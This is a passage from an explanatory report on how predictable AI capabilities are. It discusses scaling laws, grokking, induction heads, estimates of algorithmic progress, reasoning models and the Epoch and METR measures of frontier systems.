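Small choices in experimental setup also changed the results. Lourie's team compared two groups' results on the same ten tasks. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in the other. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse a conclusion about which training data was better.

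Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) fits curves that relate a model's loss on one set of text to its loss on another, or on a task. The fits extrapolated to about 20 times the compute, on a fairly small set of multiple-choice tasks. The researchers suspect that failures beyond that come from errors in estimating the lowest possible loss, the same constant that caused trouble in the Chinchilla example.
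- Other teams infer a few underlying abilities from the scores of many models, or fine-tune small models on a task to see whether the skill is within reach.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns to extrapolate from richer information about earlier results. It still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

Using a smoother metric helps with prediction. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between versions saved at different points in training. The probability the models gave to the correct text produced smoother trends, which mostly agreed with the overall loss.

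Careful tuning also improves predictions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Accuracy depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they couldn't find a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Some apparent failures of scaling laws may therefore result from poorly tuned small models. The team warns that, even with good tuning, small errors compound when one extrapolates the loss.

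The same work relies on a finding by other researchers that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their designs differ. Developers can use this finding to compare two designs, but not to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached.

### A law for one recipe

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer scales up one training method on one kind of data. If the method or the data changes, the law's constants can change too. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted Hoffmann's formula to results from a different collection of web text and got 0.353 for both exponents, with a lowest possible loss of about 1.87. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied diffusion models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. For a given amount of compute, the best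 results came from using 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla law recommends and a correspondingly smaller model.

Chinchilla was itself the result of a change in the training recipe. According to an influential scaling law from 2020, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers who followed this advice made steady progress but wasted compute. According to the corrected formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU. Nobody could have predicted that gain by extending the curve for models trained the old way, and the same is true of the gains from later changes, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

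Scaling laws relate loss to parameters, data and compute, not to time, so anyone forecasting what AI will be like in two years also has to predict how much developers will spend.

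## Training experiments in which a skill appears abruptly

Most studies of emergent abilities compare a few finished models of different sizes, so they can't show when a skill formed or what caused it. With small models, researchers can save copies throughout training, examine their internal workings, and repeat the run with one thing changed to see whether the skill appears earlier, later or not at all. The smallest experiments need so little compute that researchers can run them hundreds of times.

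### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, like hours on a clock. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network had about 400,000 parameters and received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input didn't show that 49 comes after 48. The researchers trained it on half of the table's 9,312 equations and tested it on the rest.

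Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training equations right, but it had only memorized them, and it did about as well as guessing on the test equations. Test accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps, then began to climb and was nearly perfect by about a million steps. Power's team called this late success "grokking".

The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. For one table, when the network was learning from 25 to 30 percent of the entries, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. For one complicated formula, networks did no more than memorize within the training time allowed, even with 95 percent of the table. Someone watching only test accuracy couldn't have told whether a network was about to succeed.

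Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It learned to generalize after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers then took the finished network apart and found that it was adding by rotation. It turned the numbers *a* and *b* into angles on a circle, combined the angles, and gave each possible answer *c* a score of the form

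cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

With a single value of *k*, the right answer gets the maximum score of 1, but some wrong answers come very close. If *k* is 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network added up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widened the gap. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

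The network performed much worse when any of these five frequencies was deleted from its output, and deleting everything else cut its loss by 70 percent. This is good evidence that the network worked this way.

The researchers could now look for the rotation method in copies of the network from earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, training and test loss hardly moved, but the rotation method was forming. Over this period, the network did worse and worse on sums it had already memorized when the researchers removed the five frequencies, and its loss began to fall when they kept only those frequencies.

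Test loss dropped suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes. Nanda's team attributes this to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters toward zero. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorization does, so weight decay gradually removed the memorized answers. The jump in test accuracy came after the network had learned the method. Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, though, because Power's team produced their most extreme example without it.

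This is a clear case of a skill that appeared suddenly but had a gradual cause, but it would not have helped a forecaster much. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for because they had already studied the finished network, and they say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how the frequencies arise from random starting parameters, and uses it to explain the timeline of grokking on this one task.

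Grokking also depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. The experiments above repeated a small data set thousands of times, which is not how developers train language models. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) is more relevant because its networks passed through their data only once. With nothing to memorize, they did badly on both training and test examples until they suddenly mastered the task. Before that, they had been building up useful internal features without any visible effect on performance.

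### Induction heads

Language models go through an abrupt change early in training. It involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, a type that helps a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", and the word "Mrs" comes up again. A head in an earlier layer has already tagged each token with information about the token before it. The induction head uses this information to find the token that came after "Mrs" last time, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. This works for any tokens, including random strings that appear nowhere in the training data.

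A skill that appears abruptly can also cause new mistakes. Olsson's team tested models on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. As induction heads formed, the models became better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The team tracked 34 models and measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how much the model benefits from having more text to go on. The gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. The probability that models typically gave the correct token had been at most 16 percent higher late in the text than near the start, and became about 50 percent higher. In large models, this change took perhaps 1 or 2 percent of training. It also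 left a small bump in the overall loss curve, where loss briefly fell faster than before or after.

One-layer models never went through this change, as expected if induction heads cause it, because the circuit needs a head in one layer to prepare information for a head in a later one. To test this, the researchers altered the design so that a single head could match on the token before each position. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual.

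They also removed induction heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all the benefit of the longer context disappeared. This is strong evidence that induction heads caused the benefit, but the team didn't run the same test on its full-scale models. There it could show only that induction heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, got a different result for a more useful skill, learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt this skill about as little as removing random heads, as long as the researchers kept a second type, called function vector heads. Removing function vector heads hurt the skill severely.

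Many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. If so, the abrupt change in the loss curve is a step toward learning from examples, not the whole skill.

The arrival of induction heads is also surprisingly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens after which they form:

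tokens = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*B* is the number of text passages the model processes between updates to its parameters, and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens if *B* is 16 and about 407 million if *B* is 512. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and model size made no significant difference. So a developer can predict roughly when this sudden change will happen before training starts, but only because other researchers had already discovered induction heads and measured many training runs.

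### The effect of luck

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size to do addition, and success depended on the random seed. They also trained 250 models at each size to count from one number to another.

A skill does seem to need a model of some minimum size. No one-layer model learned to count beyond the length of the sequences it had trained on, however wide the researchers made it. For addition, highly successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers. But at the size where success first becomes possible, most runs still fail, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably conclude that the skill needs a larger model than it does.

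Luck can even make larger models look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as models got wider, then rose again. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving with width across the whole range.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions. To make a question out of "The boy who can swim will race", an English speaker moves "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A model that had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "can" and produce nonsense. The question examples in training were all simple sentences for which both rules give the same answer. Among 80 models with six layers, most scored 100 percent on sentences for which the rules give different answers, and some scored 0.

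All of these models could do well on sentences like the training examples, so an ordinary test would not show which rule a model had learned. Overall loss may not show such differences either. The 80 copies of a language model that the team tested on MMLU had training losses clustered around a single value, but their losses on the exam questions fell into separate groups.

### Learning where to look

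In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when a skill appears. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

In one task, the model saw a string of characters, then saw it again without its last character, and had to supply that character. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Because the jump appears in the probability itself, the objection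 that an all-or-nothing score creates it doesn't apply.

The researchers then took the first copy that had the skill and recorded which tokens its attention heads attended to. They imposed these patterns on the copy saved just before it and left the rest of that copy unchanged. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. Two of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token to copy, much like the pair that makes up an induction circuit. The earlier copy could already do most of what the task required and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

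The copies were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so this made the skill appear earlier by less than 1 percent of training. It doesn't show that anyone could have elicited the skill halfway through the run. The researchers also tested examples one at a time and found that a model could learn different examples of the same task at different times. An average over many examples would presumably rise less abruptly.

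To study why attention patterns are hard to learn, the team used an artificial task in which the right pattern is known. The model sees 16 random bits. To predict each output bit, it has to determine whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and finding two of the right ones doesn't improve the prediction, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps as the model learned which inputs determined each output bit, one output bit after another.

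When the researchers pushed the model's attention toward the correct inputs, the flat periods disappeared and the model learned the task almost immediately. Without this help, models usually made no progress within 10,000 steps once the input grew to 32 bits, except on the simplest patterns. Models with more attention heads learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. This would help explain why larger models acquire skills sooner.

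### How sudden skills can add up to a smooth curve

A model's loss curve can be smooth even if the model learns each of thousands of skills abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive the shape of that curve in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that the *k*th skill in this order matters for a share of the text proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, so the tenth skill matters much less often than the first.

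Suppose that each piece of text depends on one skill, and that loss on it is *b* before the model learns the skill and *a* afterwards. If the model has learned the first *n* skills, its average loss is *a* plus an excess of *b* − *a* on all the text that needs a later skill:

*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (share of text that needs skills *n* + 1, *n* + 2, …)

Adding up *k*^−(α+1) over all the skills after *n* gives approximately the area under that curve from *n* to infinity, which is *n*^−α/α. So

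*L*ₙ − *a* ∝ *n*^−α

This is a smooth power law, even though each skill arrived all at once. When a model has *n* skills, the next one reduces the excess loss by a fraction of about α/*n*. Michaud's team measured α as roughly 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, a model's 1,001st skill reduces its excess loss by less than a hundredth of a percent.

To connect this to model size, the team assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model ten times larger then has ten times as many skills, but its excess loss is only 17 percent lower. A small, predictable fall in loss could therefore come with many new skills, most of them rarely useful.

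The researchers checked that this can happen by training small networks on 500 odd-or-even puzzles, some of which were much more common than others. Average loss followed a smooth power law as the researchers added data or neurons. But on any single puzzle, networks failed below a certain scale and succeeded above it, and they learned the common puzzles first.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if several skills help predict the same token, but the team concedes that gradual underlying learning might be a simpler explanation.

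They also tried to identify skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each one would change the smallest model's parameters. One group contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. Under the theory, group sizes should have declined with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24. This result is compatible with the theory, but the test isn't demanding because the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

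The assumption that skills are independent is probably wrong too. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The paper's "Domino" model matches published scaling laws better, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions experiments in which language models learned the components of a task before the task itself. If skills build on each other, one new skill could quickly make several others learnable.

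### From elementary skills to useful ones

Copying a string and continuing a numbered list are much simpler tasks than finding a flaw in a web browser. The sparse-attention experiments used models with at most 410 million parameters, and Baherwani's team considers it an open question whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

An ability like finding software flaws presumably draws on many elementary skills. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, it will improve gradually if a model learns those skills at widely separated times, and abruptly if it learns them close together. The Pythia results give some reason to expect gradual improvement, since even predicting a single token usually got better in several stages. But an ability that is useless until the model has learned the last skill could still appear suddenly, and we can't learn from small experiments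 which real abilities are like that.

Michaud's team suggests forecasting a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This would be hard for an ability that nobody has yet broken down into skills. By the same reasoning, developers can change when a skill arrives by changing the data, as Zhao and colleagues did in their MMLU experiment. The copies of the smaller model split into two groups when MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the additional training data. At 5 percent most copies failed, and above 20 percent all 80 copies scored at about the level of guessing or better.

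## How much of AI progress comes from human ideas

Developers can improve a model by using more training compute or by getting more out of the same amount. Researchers call the second kind of improvement algorithmic progress, and usually measure it by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency

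Suppose a company uses four times as much compute for this year's model as for last year's, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown twelvefold, which means the new model should be about as good as one built with last year's methods and twelve times last year's compute.

This separates ideas from money only roughly, because algorithmic progress in this sense usually includes better training data. A company can get better data by paying experts to write it or by thinking of a better way to filter web pages.

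### Measuring algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted standard collections of text. The team started from Hoffmann's scaling law, but let parameters and training text become more useful every year:

*N*_eff = *N* × *e*^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* × *e*^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

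Here *Y* is the year, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are constant rates of improvement. A newer model therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it has. Because compute is roughly 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the combined rate *a* + *b* even if a developer's actual compute stays the same.

The team's best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

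Between 2014 and 2023, progress at about this rate adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. The team attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to greater scale and the rest to better algorithms. But it never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain. It also assumed that methods improve by a constant percentage each year, so the estimate can't show whether ideas arrived steadily or in bursts.

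Most later estimates are higher, but they vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaced loss with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks, and estimated a sixfold gain a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) estimated around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between twofold and 50-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, though this figure relies mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

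There is little data on how quickly AI training becomes more efficient, because companies often don't publish how much compute they used and few benchmarks stay useful for long. One sensible comparison is between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on the MMLU exam questions, which works out to an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. Extrapolating from models released close together can give absurd results. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out about a month apart and performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

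### A few changes that matter more at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested the function that each unit applies to its input, the way the network represents word order, the method that keeps its internal numbers in a manageable range, and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. Most of the newer versions had improved efficiency less than twofold.

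They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At small scale, all the changes together made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for better data and other changes that the team couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

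The team found much of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. As compute *C* increased, the part of the loss above the minimum fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM and *C*^−0.093 for the transformer. To match a transformer that used compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, which grows as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in *C*.

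Extending these curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives much larger gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Other changes included in the total | 2.6× |
| All of them together | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total. The second is the correction to earlier advice about model size that produced Chinchilla. The earlier advice wasted little compute at the scales where researchers had tested it, but the waste grew as models got larger. By the team's formula, the correction improves compute efficiency 3.7-fold at about 10²² operations and roughly sevenfold at 10²³.

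These figures depend on extrapolating results from tiny models by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent can lower the total to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain held up better when the team varied its assumptions.

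If this is right, some measured algorithmic progress doesn't require any new ideas. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year even if researchers discover nothing. Someone who compared the same models with an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM would find no growth. The twelvefold example is therefore slightly oversimplified, because part of the threefold gain in efficiency might have come from the fourfold increase in compute.

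An idea can also look minor in a small test but matter a lot at the frontier. Suppose a new design is only as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, but above that scale its advantage grows as fast as the transformer's did. A researcher who tested it only at 10¹⁸ operations would see no benefit, even though it would be over a thousand times as efficient as the old design at 10²⁶.

Some ideas stop helping at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory can test a design at several sizes and check whether its advantage is growing, which should give some warning. Outsiders usually can't afford to do this for the largest models, so they may learn about an important idea only when a company releases a product that uses it.

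### Better data and bigger runs

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) separated improvements in models from improvements in their training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes 3.7-fold. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 collection used a trained classifier to pick out useful pages from a much larger part of the web.

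Using the 2025 recipe and the 2025 text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give. It is also far below most other estimates, partly because these small runs would miss ideas that help only at large scale.

Patel and Han think the work on model design mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models grow, the adjustments to their parameters can become extremely large or vanish, chips can run out of memory, and training can become too slow to be practical. Many of the best-known ideas of the period dealt with such problems.

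This makes it hard to say how much credit human ideas deserve. If a company spends ten times as much on a training run that would have failed without a new way to keep it stable, the usual method credits almost all of the gain to scale and almost none to the idea. The estimate that 60 to 95 percent of progress came from scale could therefore be right even if most of that progress also depended on human ideas.

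### How reasoning models came about

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that OpenAI got this improvement by fine-tuning a model on written-out reasoning and then using reinforcement learning to improve the model's own chains of steps, without using a lot more training compute. The original model was probably GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, and the additional training probably increased compute by less than 20 percent.

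Epoch AI estimated the gain by fitting a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models and calculating how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about ninefold on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and on the order of tenfold across three science and mathematics benchmarks. A similar comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models also gave a central estimate of about tenfold, but the range ran from no gain to 100-fold.

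Some skills improved far more than others. On problems from Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, a reasoning model reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*. But OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no gain. Mathematics and programming have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to reward good reasoning.

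Rewarding correct answers had already worked for Go, but it didn't work this well for language models until 2024. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that models had to become good enough to earn some reward before this kind of training could improve them. In a thousand attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in a million tries will almost certainly fail every time and have nothing to learn from, while a model that succeeds once in a hundred will get about ten right. So the method depended on earlier progress in data and scale, and several companies could have reached, at about the same time, the point where it worked.

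People in those companies were expecting something like it. Before o1 appeared, Patel reported in *Will scaling work* that almost all the researchers he talked to at big AI laboratories were "quite confident" they would get self-play to work. Here, self-play meant that a model would improve by generating and judging its own reasoning, which can work if judging reasoning is easier than producing good reasoning. The researchers wouldn't give him details because their work was confidential.

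This is decent evidence that the general idea didn't surprise insiders, and anyone who read Patel could have known that they were optimistic. But "self-play" covers many possible methods, and researchers are often confident about things that don't work. Patel also gives no date or size for the expected improvement, so someone could have expected the method to succeed eventually and still have been surprised by what o1 could do in September 2024. Benchmark scores did rise faster afterwards.

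### Improvements after training

Developers and users can also get better results from an existing model. Step-by-step prompting, for example, changes only the request. The model could already solve some problems, but people hadn't yet found the right way to ask. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual improvements made after pre-training usually helped as much as increasing training compute five- to 30-fold. The estimate is rough, and a technique that helps a lot with one kind of task may do nothing for another.

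Tools can add abilities too. A model can use a search engine to look up facts it never learned and a calculator to avoid arithmetic mistakes. On a difficult test covering 100 technical fields, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7 percent when it could use tools, more than 3 percentage points above its score without them.

Longer thinking time helps in a similar way. Epoch AI could compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and it estimated that the new training and the extra thinking contributed about equally to the improvement over the previous version. If the total improvement was tenfold, each contributed roughly threefold. But extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, so whoever runs it has to pay for the extra thinking on every question.

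In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they have far more computation per task than they used in training. This is a problem for safety tests, because a company might give a model an hour to find a software flaw, see it fail, and release it. A customer who let it work for a week might see it succeed. A failed test shows only that the model didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave it, so a released model can have abilities that its makers haven't found.

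Such gains also probably can't always be expressed as extra training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that some important changes, including reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, aren't really improvements in efficiency. Epoch AI concedes that a very large estimated gain may refer to a hypothetical training run, because there might not be enough text in the world for it.

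### Big ideas and fast followers

If a few ideas have produced most of the gains, progress might come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by occasional changes of architecture, and think future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs.

But even these ideas look fairly small when measured in years of progress. At the twelvefold yearly growth in the earlier example, which is close to the historical rate, a tenfold gain from reasoning training equals about 11 months of growth in effective compute. Gundlach's team estimates that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute, or about 21 months of growth. An idea worth ten years would have to improve efficiency by a factor of about 60 billion. A particular skill can still jump much further than the average, as competitive programming did with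 o1.

Reasoning models give some support to Christiano's view that competition smooths progress, because somebody releases a weaker version first. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score per model, Epoch AI gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
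| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, passed OpenAI's preview in about four months. Anthropic came within a point of the full o1 in ten weeks, and Google passed it in three and a half months. The uncertainty in some of these scores is larger than the gaps between them, but OpenAI clearly didn't keep a lead of several years. OpenAI's own improvement also came in stages. The full model improved on the preview by more than one would expect if the preview had already captured the whole benefit.

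Fast copying doesn't necessarily make progress at the frontier smoother, though. If one company releases a much better model and everyone else matches it three months later, the best available capabilities have still jumped. Rivals released reasoning models quickly, which suggests that some were already working on them, but it could also mean that the method was easy to copy once they knew it worked.

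Followers have an advantage over leaders because they can train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. This helps a company reach a level that others have reached, but doesn't by itself take it any further. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. That is a reason to expect dangerous abilities to spread quickly, but the figure doesn't measure how fast new abilities appear. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of benchmark performance has also been dropping five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and better hardware.

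Rivals might find it harder to keep up if the best ideas need enormous amounts of compute, because a small company that copied such an idea would get much less out of it than a large one. There was little sign of this by the summer of 2026, at least among the stronger followers. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, a level OpenAI's best model had first passed only four months earlier. An idea would be more likely to cause a jump if only one company were pursuing it and its value appeared only in very large training runs. Rivals would then have no weaker versions of their own, and even the company's own researchers might not have been able to tell from small experiments how much the idea would help.

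## The measured record of leading AI systems

The index that shows how quickly OpenAI's rivals caught up can also show whether the leading models' capabilities have ever jumped. The other long-running measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Both measures are statistical estimates that have become harder to trust as models have improved.

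### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

It is hard to compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026 on a single test. The older model fails nearly every question on a hard test, and the newer one passes nearly every question on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and looks for the values that best fit the known results:

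expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The formula can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models took both of their benchmarks.

The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between two models released almost 14 months apart. Nobody knows whether a point near 170 represents as much added ability as a point near 130, and a straight line on this scale might be a curve on an equally reasonable scale.

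Nearly perfect scores cause more trouble. Under the formula, a rise from 95 to 97 percent on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50 to 63 percent, so a couple of faulty official answers in a hundred can distort the result. Epoch AI can fix this by adding harder tests, but that also shifts existing index scores. In an edition of the index with models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In a later edition they scored 153.1 and 153.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead although neither model had changed.

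The later edition gives Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The interval extends about 3 points on either side of the score, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. The index can therefore detect a lead of a year, but not one of a few weeks.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled people to attempt each of its tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model try each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t*. In simplified form:

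chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 11 percent of 16-hour tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method.

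A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

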